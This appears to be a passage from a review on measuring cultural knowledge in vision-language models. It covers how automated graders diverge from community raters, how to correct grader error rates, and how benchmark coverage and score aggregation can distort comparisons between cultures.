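| Norm violation | Someone behaves in a way the community would find wrong | A person wearing a hat at a hospital appointment in Mozambique |
| Register conflation | The language is the wrong variety or tone | Portuguese with constructions typical of Brazil in a Mozambican story |
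| Cross-modal inconsistency | The text and the picture conflict | A picture with a different setting from the paragraph |
| Stereotyping | The story reduces the community to a few tropes | The same visual tropes in picture after picture |
| Omission | The story lacks local detail | A story that "anybody from any culture could narrate" |

The umxhentso story would pass a check for the word "umxhentso", even though it described the dance as food. "This is very AI," said the participant who found the mistake. A Hausa story made a subtler mistake when it recommended boiling tuwo shinkafa, a rice dish, instead of frying it. The Hausa representatives said they would never fry it.

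Forced insertion is harder to detect because the story may contain nothing false. The Kikuyu name was genuine, so a check for it would give a 1, but participants felt it had been "thrown in". Whether a check catches substitution depends on which words it searches for. A search for a particular Kikuyu dish would record a miss for the story with sadza, while a general list of African cultural words would count sadza as a hit.

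The share of markers labelled as connected is also a poor guide to how representatives score a whole story. Xichangana representatives labelled 72% of their text markers and 67% of their image markers as connected, but gave the stories an average score of only 24.5. AmaXhosa representatives labelled 57% of their image markers as connected and gave an average score of 62.8. Omissions may explain part of this, because representatives cannot mark details that a story leaves out. Each Xichangana representative marked about seven connected pieces of text per story, roughly half as many as each Kikuyu representative.

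### Grader scores by community

Five VLMs (Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5.5 and two sizes of Qwen 3.5) scored the same stories on the same 0–100 scale the representatives used, but their instructions contained no examples from the communities. Each scored every story three times, and Ochieng and colleagues averaged the results. In the table, agreement is an intraclass correlation between individual representatives, and the last two columns give the range across the five graders.

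| Community | Representatives | Agreement between them | Their average score | Correlation with graders | Graders' average minus theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | 6 | 0.63 | 65.6 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa | 3 | 0.81 | 57.4 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu | 4 | 0.60 | 76.2 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana | 4 | 0.33 | 24.5 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |
| AmaXhosa | 2 | 0.63 | 62.8 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |

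All five graders ranked the Luo stories much as the representatives did. For the AmaXhosa stories, none of the correlations was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Having only two people rate those stories does not fully explain the weak correlations. The researchers estimate the reliability of the two raters' average score at 0.77, so a perfect grader could still reach a correlation of about 0.88 (the square root of 0.77).

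The graders' scores for Xichangana were about 35 to 45 points too high. The representatives' average of 24.5 is in the scoring guide's band for weak or generic use of cultural markers. The graders' averages were in the 60s, the band for stories that incorporate most markers meaningfully.

The four Xichangana representatives agreed that the stories were poor but disagreed about which were slightly less poor. Their intraclass correlation was only 0.33, but this statistic compares disagreement between raters with differences between stories, and these stories barely differed, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The representatives' scores are therefore a weak basis for ranking the stories, but good evidence that the automated graders were far too generous.

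It is unclear why the graders gave such generous scores. These were the only stories in Portuguese, and a grader may accept fluent Brazilian Portuguese that a Mozambican would find foreign. A grader might also give credit for a story's few local details without accounting for how many are missing.

Errors of this size can hide differences between communities. On average, the representatives scored the Kikuyu stories almost 52 points higher than the Xichangana ones. Kimi K2.6 scored the Kikuyu stories 16 points lower than the representatives did and the Xichangana stories 38 points higher, which put Xichangana about two points ahead. A developer with only Kimi's scores would therefore miss the gap the representatives reported, although 52 points is not an exact measure of that gap because the two groups of representatives may have used the scale differently.

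Running a grader again would not reveal that it differs from the community, because it can differ in the same way each time. Ochieng and colleagues also compared the pieces of text that graders and people picked out as cultural markers, using an overlap measure on which 1 means identical choices. The overlap was 0.78 between separate runs of a grader and 0.42 between two people, but 0.22 between graders and people, even when partial matches counted.

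### Swapped names in Indian maths problems

The gap between automated graders and people can also depend on which model produced the text. In *DIWALI*, Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar (2025) asked seven small text-only models to rewrite American school maths problems for readers in India. They scored the results automatically by calculating what share of each model's replacements appeared on a list they had compiled of 8,817 Indian foods, festivals, names and other items. Five people from different parts of India also rated 50 rewritten problems per model from 0 to 5 for cultural relevance, and two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, served as graders.

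The graders' average scores were 0.50 to 2.46 points higher than the human averages. The gap was widest for the weakest model, Llama 3.2 1B, which people scored at 0.75 and the graders at 2.71 and 3.21. This model also had the highest share of replacements that exactly matched the word list, so it ranked first on that measure despite having the lowest human score.

Subtracting a fixed amount from the graders' scores would not make them match people's scores. People's averages for the seven models ranged from 0.75 to 2.68, but Mistral's all lay between 3.17 and 3.35, so it hardly distinguished good work from bad. Both graders also ranked Mistral 7B's rewriting first, although people ranked it fourth.

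Sahoo and colleagues suspect that the graders score simple changes, such as swapped names, too highly. In one problem, Billy sells DVDs to eight customers on a Tuesday. Llama 3.1 8B changed this to Rohan selling CDs to eight customers on Diwali. The name and the festival are Indian, but selling CDs has no particular connection with Diwali. Under the scoring guide, a rewrite that only swaps names should get a 2, so averages above 3 fit their suspicion.

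They did not test it directly, for example by giving the graders problems in which only the names had changed. The guide for the human raters is also ambiguous on this point. Its example of a perfect 5 changes only two names, apparently because the rest of the problem, about how long two friends slept, needed no adaptation. This ambiguity may be one reason pairs of human raters agreed only modestly, with a kappa between 0.21 and 0.59.

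### Fluent answers about Igbo culture

Separate marks for language and content make it easier to see where a grader goes wrong. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, which tested text-only models on 296 questions about Igbo life in Nigeria, covering subjects such as kinship, food and proverbs. For 59 of the questions, eight models wrote short explanations in English and in Igbo. A native-speaker linguist marked each answer from 0 to 2 on four qualities. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the eight models, then marked 1,238 of the same answers, all from the other seven so that it would not grade its own work.

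| Quality | What it measures | Linguist's average | Grader's average | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic quality | Fluency and grammar | 1.49 | 1.58 | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic proficiency | Whether the answer suits the context | 0.77 | 1.56 | 0.26 |
| Epistemic fidelity | Whether the content is accurate and specific to the culture | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Representational richness | Depth and nuance of the cultural content | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

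The grader and the linguist agreed closely on language but hardly at all on cultural content. On pragmatic proficiency, they ranked the answers in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.88, but the grader's marks were about 0.8 points higher. Lowering the grader's marks could correct much of that difference. On epistemic fidelity, the rank correlation was only 0.28, so rescaling the marks would not make the two agree.

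Gaps in the grader's own knowledge are a likely reason it accepted other models' mistakes. When Gemini 2.0 Flash answered these questions itself, the linguist judged only 26% of its explanations fully correct, so it may have missed errors that it would have made too. The small model behind SEA-LAVE carries the same risk.

The evidence on cultural content, however, comes from one strict rater, a linguist who classified 93% of the English answers primarily as hallucinations and gave every answer the same mark for richness as for fidelity. Yet seven of the eight models answered at least 96% of the English multiple-choice questions correctly. The wrong options may have been too easy to reject. One was that a proverb about sharing within the family calls for "absolute egalitarianism", which a model could rule out without knowing the proverb. Some of the explanations may also have been better than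 the linguist's marks suggest. Uzor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the automated grader's errors from one rater's judgement, and plan a study with two raters.

### When members of different cultures disagree

If a second Igbo rater disagreed with the first about what a proverb means, researchers could investigate by consulting other speakers or written sources. Some cultural questions have no single correct answer. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of convenience store food, which people in the United States associate with low quality and people in mainland China associate with fresh, reliable meals. The two groups could sensibly give the same photograph different scores.

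The VOIR DIRE benchmark has 626 images of food, fashion and architecture, half of them American and half Chinese. An image generator made them in matched pairs, such as an American and a Chinese celebratory meal, and both images in a pair come with the same question. Five US and five Chinese raters, all familiar with both cultures, answered the questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

Raters within each group agreed closely. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters, was 0.86 for the US group and 0.74 for the Chinese group. The correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.12, and their ratings of the same image differed by 1.77 points on average, or 2.89 points for Chinese food. Both groups recognised which culture an image belonged to, so they disagreed about how to judge the content.

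Six VLMs then rated the images: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout from US companies, and GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL Flash from Chinese ones. Their average distance from each group's ratings was as follows:

| Images | Distance from US raters | Distance from Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

Lee and colleagues attribute this pattern to two failures. The graders almost never gave a 1 or a 2, and they leaned towards one culture's norms. The first failure is clear from the 213 images that the US raters scored at 2 or below, where only 10% to 24% of the graders' ratings were that low.

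The second is harder to establish, because leniency could produce much of the same pattern. US raters scored the American images 2.2 points higher than the Chinese ones, while Chinese raters scored the Chinese images 0.85 points higher. A grader that gave nearly every image a 4 would therefore tend to match US raters on American images and Chinese raters on Chinese images, even if it had no cultural preference. The graders came close to this, since their ratings of the two sets differed by only 0.16 points.

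Lee and colleagues argue that a cultural lean remains after they reduce the graders' leniency. When told to answer as an American, five of the six graders were still closer to the Chinese raters on the Chinese images. But even with the most effective version of that instruction, only 22% to 27% of the graders' ratings were low for images that US raters disliked. Most of the leniency remained, so it could explain the result.

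Showing the graders five sample ratings did not help. It moved them further towards the Chinese raters on Chinese images, and it hardly mattered whether the samples came from US or Chinese raters. A grader's country of origin made a difference of only about 0.1 points.

The researchers chose the items to divide the two groups, so the correlation of −0.12 does not show how often Americans and Chinese people disagree in general. There were also few raters, all between 24 and 30 years old. A check with 30 pairs of real photographs produced a weaker version of the same pattern.

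#### Factual and evaluative checks

The researchers discarded some draft questions that were too factual. One asked how appropriate a navy suit was for a law firm. Pilot raters from both countries gave the suit the highest rating, because the same dress convention applies in both.

A content check is normally factual in this sense. If the question is what an instrument is called, evidence can show that an answer is wrong and, in principle, settle a disagreement between graders and people. A question may have several right answers, such as the Yoruba and Igbo names for the same drum, but the test designer can accept them all.

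Accepting every defensible answer does not work for evaluative questions, such as whether a meal looks appetising, because it would leave nothing to test. Averaging ratings across groups can produce a score that nobody gave. If US raters give an image a 2 and Chinese raters give it a 5, a grader that answers 3.5 matches the average but agrees with neither group. For such questions, "agreement with humans" means little unless a paper specifies which humans. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for each group.

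The scores for the African stories combine judgements of fact, such as whether umxhentso is a dance, with judgements on which people from the same community can reasonably disagree, such as how generic a story feels. A single score from 0 to 100 does not show which kind of judgement a grader got wrong.

### Calibrating one grader to art experts

If people's judgements are the standard, a developer can use a sample of them to adjust a grader's scores. Yu and colleagues did this for art critiques in their companion study to VULCA-BENCH. The first of their framework's three tiers is a set of automatic measures, including keyword coverage. In the second, Claude Opus 4.5 rates each critique from 1 to 5 on coverage, cultural alignment, depth, accuracy and writing quality. The third adjusts the average of those five ratings to match scores from human experts.

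The adjustment uses an S-shaped curve. If *S* is the grader's average rating, the calibrated score is

$$S^* = 1 + \frac{4}{1 + e^{-(aS+b)}}$$

which always lies between 1 and 5. Yu and colleagues chose *a* and *b* to fit the experts' scores for 295 critiques, then tested the curve on another 155. The average error fell from 0.454 to 0.446 points, an improvement of 1.7%. For Islamic and Indian art, the error rose by more than 6%, although the test included only 18 Islamic critiques.

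A curve like this could not have helped much more. It raises or lowers scores without changing their order, so if the grader gives the worse of two critiques a higher score, that critique still scores higher after calibration. It also applies the same adjustment to every tradition, so it cannot correct a grader that scores one tradition too high and another too low.

Yu and colleagues relied on one grader because different graders disagreed so much. In a comparison, GPT-4o gave an average score of 4.52 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave 3.42. The intraclass correlations between pairs of graders ranged from −0.50 to 0.12. A negative value means that the graders differed more than unrelated scores would. This disagreement is a good reason not to average the scores, but it does not show that the chosen grader is right. Even the experts agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.54 for coverage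 and writing and 0.35 for alignment, depth and accuracy.

### How unequal errors distort a comparison

For a check scored 1 or 0, two figures describe a grader's errors. Sensitivity (*Se*) is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and specificity (*Sp*) is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If *p* is the true share of correct answers, the grader will report an apparent rate of

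$$q = p \times Se + (1-p) \times (1-Sp)$$

The first term comes from correct answers that the grader accepts, and the second from incorrect answers that it accepts by mistake.

Suppose that a model answers 60% of questions about culture A correctly and 40% of those about culture B. The grader is reliable for culture A, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. For culture B, these fall to 0.80 and 0.60. The apparent rates are

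$$q_A = 0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.61$$

$$q_B = 0.4 \times 0.80 + 0.6 \times 0.40 = 0.56$$

The true gap of 20 points now appears to be 5. Culture A's score is almost right, but culture B's is 16 points too high because the grader accepts many wrong answers. If the grader's specificity for culture B fell to 0.50, the apparent rate for that culture would be 62%, and the model would appear to do slightly better on culture B than on culture A, even though it actually does worse.

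A single figure for agreement with people would hide how much the grader's accuracy differs between cultures. In this example, it correctly judges 93% of the answers about culture A and 68% of those about culture B. With equal numbers of questions, overall agreement is about 80%, close to the 79% for GPT-4o's answers in CulturalVQA. An overall figure like this could come from equal error rates across countries or very unequal ones.

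#### Correcting the rates

If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are known for each culture, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

This gives 0.51 / 0.85, or 60%, for culture A and 0.16 / 0.40, or 40%, for culture B. Sensitivity and specificity must be measured separately for each culture. Pooling all the answers gives a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.72, and correcting both cultures with these values gives 54% for culture A and 46% for culture B. The correction widens the gap from 5 points to 8, still less than half the true gap of 20. A single calibration curve for all art traditions has the same limitation.

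To estimate sensitivity and specificity, members of each culture have to mark a random sample of the answers without seeing the grader's decisions. The sample must contain enough correct answers to estimate sensitivity and enough incorrect ones to estimate specificity. If it has *n₁* correct and *n₀* incorrect answers, and the grader has marked *N* others, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

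$$\frac{1}{Se+Sp-1}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N} + \frac{p^2\,Se(1-Se)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{n_0}}$$

The fraction in front matters most when a grader is weak. For culture B it is 1 / 0.40, so it multiplies every uncertainty by 2.5. With 100 human-marked answers per culture and 1,000 marked by the grader, the 95% margins are:

| | Culture A | Culture B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected grader score | ±7 points | ±24 points |
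| Average of the 100 human marks alone | ±10 points | ±10 points |

For culture A, adding the grader's marks to the human marks gives a more precise estimate than the human marks alone. For culture B, the correction removes the bias but leaves so much uncertainty that the developer would do better to ignore the grader and report the human average. A small sample of human marks is therefore useful even when it shows that the grader is too unreliable to be worth correcting.

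The grader's error rates can also change with the model being tested. A stronger model may make subtler mistakes, such as naming a closely related instrument, and a grader may accept these more often than obvious ones. In CulturalVQA, the grader agreed with people less often about Gemini's answers than about GPT-4o's. Before comparing two models on one culture, a developer would need people to mark answers from both.

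## Which cultures the references cover, and how score gaps are read

Human marking can correct a grader's errors, but not gaps in the benchmark itself. A model gets no credit for knowing a festival that no item shows. If an item shows the festival but its reference lists only one community's name for it, a model that gives another community's name scores 0 on that item. A hit rate therefore depends on which countries the designers included, where they found the images, who wrote the references and in what language, and how many answers they accepted.

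### How a practice gets into the references

In *GIMMICK*, Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues built a benchmark from UNESCO's records of intangible cultural heritage, such as festivals, rituals and crafts. Its 728 entries come from 144 countries, an unusually wide range, but are spread unevenly across regions. Western Europe and North America have 149 entries for 23 countries, while sub-Saharan Africa has 73 for 40.

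For the image questions, GPT-4o wrote 17,369 question-answer pairs. A program discarded every pair whose answer did not appear word for word in UNESCO's description of the practice. Trained annotators then reviewed pairs from the remainder and approved 2,233. A local name missing from the description could not become a reference, even if everyone who takes part in the practice uses it.

In *IndicVisionBench*, Faraz, Akash and colleagues (2025) tried to even out coverage within India. Volunteers contributed 615 usable photographs of their own, but several regions and topics still had too few images. Cultural experts then added 3,502 openly licensed pictures from Google searches, aiming for about 100 from each state or union territory. This corrects the balance between states, but practices that people seldom photograph or upload are still likely to be missing.

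The choice of questions narrows the references further. Yadav and colleagues reviewed 35 papers on images and culture, a selection they describe as illustrative, and found little consistency in the categories of question. CulturalVQA has five categories. Another benchmark, CVQA, has ten, adapted from a general test of visual question answering. CVQA's questions about a photograph of a Filipino rice cake cover its name and when people usually sell it. A model gets no credit for being able to answer other questions that Yadav and colleagues raise, including who prepares the cake, whether it has religious significance and whether people make it at home.

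They also recommend that insiders decide what an image means, as in photovoice, a method in which communities take and discuss their own photographs. The choice of annotator can affect even a plain description. Yadav and colleagues cite research in which East Asian viewers paid more attention to context and relationships in a scene, and Western viewers to the main objects.

Recruiting a few people from a culture may not be enough to represent it. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), a text-only study of cultural values, concludes that belonging to a culture does not make someone's judgements representative of it, and recommends broad sampling. Random subsets of real people were a better substitute for the full sample than language models playing members of a culture.

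GIMMICK is entirely in English, and Schneider and colleagues regard English scores as an upper bound for most models. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which uses only text questions, separates general proficiency in a language from access to cultural knowledge. Models were consistently more proficient in English, but nearly all had better access to local knowledge in the local language. A model's English score may therefore be its highest and still understate its cultural knowledge.

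### Majority-focused benchmarks

*Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment* (Wu, Chin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 105 text-only benchmarks. It classified 102 (97.1%) as majority-focused, meaning they test a group's most typical practices or views. The other three were diversity-aware, meaning they also represent variation within the group.

The benchmarks identified groups mainly by region (80 of the 105) and language (61). Only eight used religion and seven used ethnicity. The survey gives region's share as 37.9%, but that is a share of all group labels, and many benchmarks have several. Bagheri Nezhad interprets the survey as showing a concentration on national-level categories. But "region" can also mean a larger area such as Southeast Asia, so the figure of 80 is not a count of benchmarks that use countries.

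In an example from Wu and colleagues, a test on food in Singapore covers only Chinese dishes, so a model can get full marks without knowing anything about the country's Malay and Indian cooking. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that a dataset can cover many countries and still focus on the majority within each.

The 97.1% figure depends partly on the researchers' decision to classify benchmarks by scoring method. They typically counted benchmarks scored by accuracy as majority-focused and those that compare distributions of answers as diversity-aware. The three diversity-aware benchmarks all concern values and opinions, for which surveys record how many people gave each answer. By this standard, most content checks would count as majority-focused, even if their references included the names that several minorities use. The survey of benchmarks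 therefore shows that they rarely measure variation within a group, but it doesn't show how often their references omit minorities.

### The audit of SimpleQA and Chatbot Arena

A single contributor can distort a benchmark's coverage. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung (2026) audited two text-only evaluations, including OpenAI's SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions that must each have a single indisputable answer. Of these, 362 concern the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Colombia accounts for 128 of the 362, and 117 of those ask when a municipality was founded. The researchers traced this cluster to one contributor.

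Almost a third of the Global South questions therefore test one type of record from one country. A model that memorised the founding dates could gain up to 32 points on a Global South score without learning anything about the rest of the region. The single-answer rule also favours this type of question. One item asks what year the municipality of Sonsón was founded, which has an official answer, but the longer history of the people who lived there does not fit the format.

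Zahra and colleagues also scored each question from 0 to 2 on six possible cultural shortcomings, such as excluding oral knowledge. SimpleQA averaged 1.78 out of 12, compared with 0.64 for 50 contrast questions they put together. Most of this difference comes from the dimension for relying mainly on English sources, where every SimpleQA question got 1 point and every contrast question got 0. Without that dimension, the averages are 0.78 and 0.64.

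A mark of 1 also means that alternatives to English sources exist, so it does not support the abstract's statement that every question requires English-language verification. On two other dimensions, raters agreed less than chance would predict, even after trying to resolve their differences. The count of Colombian questions does not depend on these ratings, so it is the stronger finding.

The other evaluation, Chatbot Arena, has no reference answers. Users compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. In a sample of 600 conversations, 76.3% of the prompts were in English, the language of an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. Many people write in English as a second language, so the users' cultures can't be inferred from these figures. But rankings based on such conversations are weak evidence of how well a model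 serves people who write in Arabic.

### Shared practices, minorities and diasporas

*Cultural Authenticity* (2026), a text-only study, describes grouping people by country as the norm in the field. This works well enough for a practice that is nearly universal in one country and rare elsewhere, but badly for a dish such as shakshuka, which belongs to the cuisines of several countries in North Africa and the Levant. If the reference for a photograph of shakshuka is "Tunisia", the answer "Libya" scores 0.

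In GIMMICK, 11.4% of the entries, or about 83, belong to two or more countries. Schneider and colleagues therefore ask a separate multiple-choice question about each country of origin, so they do not have to assign a shared practice to only one country.

Using smaller areas helps represent minorities, but it still misses some of them. Faraz and colleagues assigned most of their images to an Indian state or territory, while 320 could be linked only to India as a whole. They then translated some of the questions into each region's dominant language, which leaves out people there who speak a minority language.

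Scoring by country can also penalise a model for recognising a festival that a diaspora celebrates. Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models*, tested country recognition with photographs and used their GPS coordinates to determine the correct country. Tamil communities in South Africa also celebrate Thaipusam, and a photograph of their procession would be labelled "South Africa". A model that recognised the festival and answered "Malaysia" would score 0, while one that ignored the festival and read a South African street sign would score 1. A check for the name "Thaipusam" avoids this problem because the name is the same wherever people hold the procession.

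### How CAIRE rates several cultures

When the question is about a practice's origin, a benchmark can accept several countries, but someone has to decide which ones. CAIRE, the method that rates an image's relevance to each culture from 1 to 5, could suggest candidates. In the published version, Yayavaram and colleagues describe three steps:

1. An encoder, a model that converts images and text into comparable lists of numbers, searches BabelNet, a knowledge base with 6 million entries, for the 20 closest matches to the image.
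2. A program selects the entry whose name best fits the image.
3. A VLM receives the image and the Wikipedia article for that entry, and rates the image's relevance to each culture separately.

If *N(I)* is the set of matches for image *I*, the program selects the entry

$$e^* = \arg\max_{e \in N(I)} \text{sim}(I, \text{name}(e))$$

where "sim" is the similarity between the image and the name. Let *p_c(r)* be the probability that the VLM assigns to rating *r* for culture *c* after receiving the image and the article. The final rating is the most probable one:

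$$s_c = \arg\max_{1 \le r \le 5} \; p_c(r)$$

The user supplies the culture labels, which don't have to be countries. For a photograph of a djembe, a West African drum, the labels might include the Caribbean, the Mandinka people and Afrobeat.

Yayavaram and colleagues tested CAIRE on 68 rare concepts, counting a rating above 3 as a "yes". CAIRE with Qwen2.5-VL reached an F1 score of 65.5. The same model scored 41.0 without the retrieved article, and GPT-4o mini, the best of the models without retrieval, scored 43.1. The test may favour CAIRE because GPT-4o produced the correct labels and the researchers checked them against Wikipedia, which CAIRE also uses.

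In an earlier version of the paper, a text-only model given the article but not the image scored 68.9, slightly higher than Qwen2.5-VL with both. Finding the right entry is therefore crucial, and CAIRE did so for 86% of the items.

The article helped less with everyday subjects such as breakfast and clothing. On natural photographs, it raised the average correlation with people's ratings from 0.61 to 0.66. The correlation rose for seven of the ten countries but fell for India, Nigeria and the United States. With the article, correlations ranged from 0.58 for Mexico to 0.74 for India and Russia. Yayavaram and colleagues suggest that uneven coverage in the knowledge base and in the encoder's training data may explain these differences. CAIRE can help a designer find countries that a single label leaves out, but people from those countries still need to check its suggestions, especially where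 Wikipedia has little information.

### Regional gaps in GIMMICK

Unequal coverage affects what a benchmark can measure. Among the regions it does cover, scores often differ widely. On GIMMICK's image questions, the largest open models averaged 24.04% for Western Europe and North America and 9.32% for sub-Saharan Africa, a gap of 14.72 points. GPT-4o did best, with 25.44% overall. The models were current in 2024, so the scores are out of date.

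These scores are low partly because an answer counted as correct only if it began with the reference. If the reference was "drum", the answer "a drum" would fail. Schneider and colleagues rescored the answers with GPT-4o, which raised the scores but left the regional pattern unchanged.

The pattern mostly reversed on another GIMMICK task, in which models chose a practice's region of origin from four options. Models scored lowest on practices from Western Europe and North America, and the researchers suggest this is because practices from elsewhere look or sound more distinctive. A model can apparently tell that a practice is African without being able to answer a detailed question about it, so "worse on African culture" is too broad a description of the 14.72-point gap.

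### Country and regional results from 2025 and 2026

Kadiyala and colleagues asked five VLMs and their variants to name the country in 21,100 photographs, 100 from each of 211 countries and territories. They asked an open question, then gave five options, with the wrong ones either chosen at random or taken mainly from neighbouring countries. These are average accuracies for some of the regions:

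| Images from | Open question | Similar countries as options | Random countries as options |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 49.1% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| North America | 41.9% | 73.7% | 80.2% |
| Western Europe | 30.9% | 57.9% | 77.5% |
| Southern Africa | 20.4% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| Central America | 11.1% | 69.7% | 68.0% |

Western Europe scored 10.5 points higher than Southern Africa on the open question but 16.3 points lower when the options were similar countries. Neither gap alone is enough to tell which region the models know better. South Asia scored higher than Western Europe in all three formats, so a general preference for the West does not explain the results. Kadiyala and colleagues suggest that models do better on countries that are common in the training data, such as India and the United States. Guessing may also have raised North America's score, since models often answered "USA"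 in the open format.

Newer models also score unevenly across countries. *ValueGround* (2026) tests whether VLMs can match the typical values of 13 countries to pictures of the answer options. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest for 11 countries, and GPT-5-mini scored highest for Great Britain (78.2%) and, narrowly, Australia. Most models did relatively poorly on Mexico, Turkey, India, Brazil and Russia. These scores measure knowledge of values, not how well the models name dishes or festivals.

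The museum test by Jiang and colleagues is closer to a content check. GPT-5.4-mini got 36.7% of fields right for objects from the Americas, compared with 62.4% for objects from its best region. The older GPT-4.1-mini scored slightly higher on the Americas, at 40.6%, but the margins of error overlap.

In *NormViz*, Yerukola and colleagues count how many of the 21 models score below their own overall average for each of 16 countries. This keeps a country from looking difficult just because some models do badly everywhere. But a high count could mean either that models know little about the country or that its pairs of images are harder to tell apart.

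### When the average rises and the lowest score falls

A single overall score hides these differences. Let *nₖ* be the number of items for culture *k*, *Hₖ* its hit rate and *K* the number of cultures. An average over items and an average over cultures are

$$H_{\text{items}} = \frac{\sum_k n_k H_k}{\sum_k n_k} \qquad H_{\text{cultures}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H_k$$

In this invented example, a developer replaces an old model with a new one:

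| | Items | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture A | 800 | 70% | 76% |
| Culture B | 150 | 50% | 50% |
| Culture C | 50 | 30% | 20% |
| **Average over items** | | **65.0%** | **69.3%** |
| **Average over cultures** | | **50.0%** | **48.7%** |

The average over items rises by 4.3 points because culture A supplies 80% of the items. The score for culture C, already the lowest, falls by a third. The average falls when each culture has equal weight, but gains for other cultures could still offset a fall for culture C in that average. A developer who wants to protect the worst-served culture therefore has to report that culture's score separately.

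The lowest score is often also the least reliable. Culture C's fall amounts to five fewer hits on 50 items. GIMMICK averages only 15 or 16 image questions per country, and Schneider and colleagues warn against using these questions to judge single countries. If a model had a 25% chance of answering each question correctly and each country had 15 questions, about two of the 144 countries would score zero by chance.

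### Gaps with no difference in knowledge

Larger samples reduce the effect of luck, but scores can still differ even when a model's knowledge of two cultures is equally good. One cause is that the questions about each culture can cover a different mix of topics. On GIMMICK's image questions, closed models answered 30% of questions about food correctly but only 8% of those about rituals. Suppose these rates were the same for two countries. If 70% of one country's questions were about food and 30% about rituals, its score would be 23.4%. With the proportions reversed, the other country would score 14.6%, almost nine points lower, entirely because of the choice of questions.

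Like unequal grader errors, incomplete references can create a false gap. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly for each of two cultures. If the references cover 95% of its correct answers for the first culture but only 75% for the second, perhaps because the second culture's practices have several names, the model scores 57% and 45%.

An equal number of images per country does not solve these problems. Kadiyala and colleagues argue that their balanced dataset ensures that accuracy gaps come from bias in the models, but one country's 100 photographs may be easier to identify than another's. For example, they may include more shop signs, which may reveal the country immediately, and fewer empty fields. With 100 items each and scores near 50%, the margin of error for the difference between two countries is also about 14 points. Country scores from CulturalVQA and Rice-VL need the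 same caution because each country has its own images.

### Comparisons that hold up

Score changes within one country are easier to interpret. If a model scores 40% on a set of Nigerian items and its successor scores 50% on the same items, item difficulty cannot explain the rise. With enough items, the rise is good evidence that the new model does better on that material, but it does not show that the model now serves Nigerians as well as Brazilians.

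Such a comparison is less fair if one of the models helped make the test. Gemini models drafted the questions for IndicVisionBench, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored highest on all six English question types. Its lead was largest on questions with a false premise, where it scored 5.79 out of 10 and GPT-4o scored 2.95. Some of that lead may reflect familiarity with the style of the questions. SimpleQA, by contrast, puts GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 at a disadvantage, because OpenAI selected its questions partly for being difficult for those models.

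Matched items can isolate the effect of one change. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.79 on false-premise questions in English and 2.73 in Telugu, but the English score comes from the full English set, so the images differ as well as the language. Faraz and colleagues made a fairer comparison by asking the same questions about the same 106 images in English and ten Indian languages. Kadiyala and colleagues also kept their photographs the same when they changed the prompt language. Switching from English to Portuguese raised accuracy on Brazil and lowered it on Portugal, though the effect of language on overall accuracy was below 2%.

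Comparing two cultures is harder because their items cannot be identical. Designers can at least compare food with food and rituals with rituals, which would remove the nine-point gap in the example above. They can also check whether people from each culture find the questions about their own culture equally easy.

A gap between regions can shrink in relative terms while growing in percentage points. Telling models the country in GIMMICK raised scores by about 50% in most regions, and almost doubled them for sub-Saharan Africa in two large models. If the average of 9.32% doubled, it would gain about 9 points, while a 50% increase on 24.04% would add 12, so the gap in points would grow.

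Researchers can compare models' gaps on the same items even when the size of each gap is uncertain. In GIMMICK, scores for sub-Saharan Africa were 63% lower than for Western Europe and North America among the smallest models, but 42% lower among the closed ones. The closed group includes GPT-4o, which wrote the questions, so part of the group's advantage may come from that. Harder questions about Africa could explain some of the drop in each group, but both groups answered the same questions, so unequal difficulty alone is unlikely to explain why the drop was so much smaller in the closed models.

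## Stereotypes, erasure and other bias that a content check does not detect

Unequal accuracy is a form of bias, so a model that closes the gap between its scores for different regions is less biased in that respect. It is tempting to expect more from a better cultural score. If a model knows more about a culture, it should also stereotype its members less and leave the culture out less often. This reasoning has three premises:

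1. Cultural bias comes from missing knowledge.
2. The benchmark measures that knowledge.
3. A model that has the knowledge will use it fairly.

There is some truth in each premise, but none of them holds in general.

### Bias from missing knowledge

The first premise has some experimental support. For *When Tom Eats Kimchi*, Kim, Thu and colleagues (2025) collected photographs of food, festivals and clothing from Azerbaijan, Myanmar, South Korea, the UK and the US, each showing at least one person. They then used an image generator to replace the person with someone of African, Caucasian, East Asian or South Asian appearance, while the food or clothing was meant to stay the same. They asked three VLMs to name the country that the food, festival or clothing came from.

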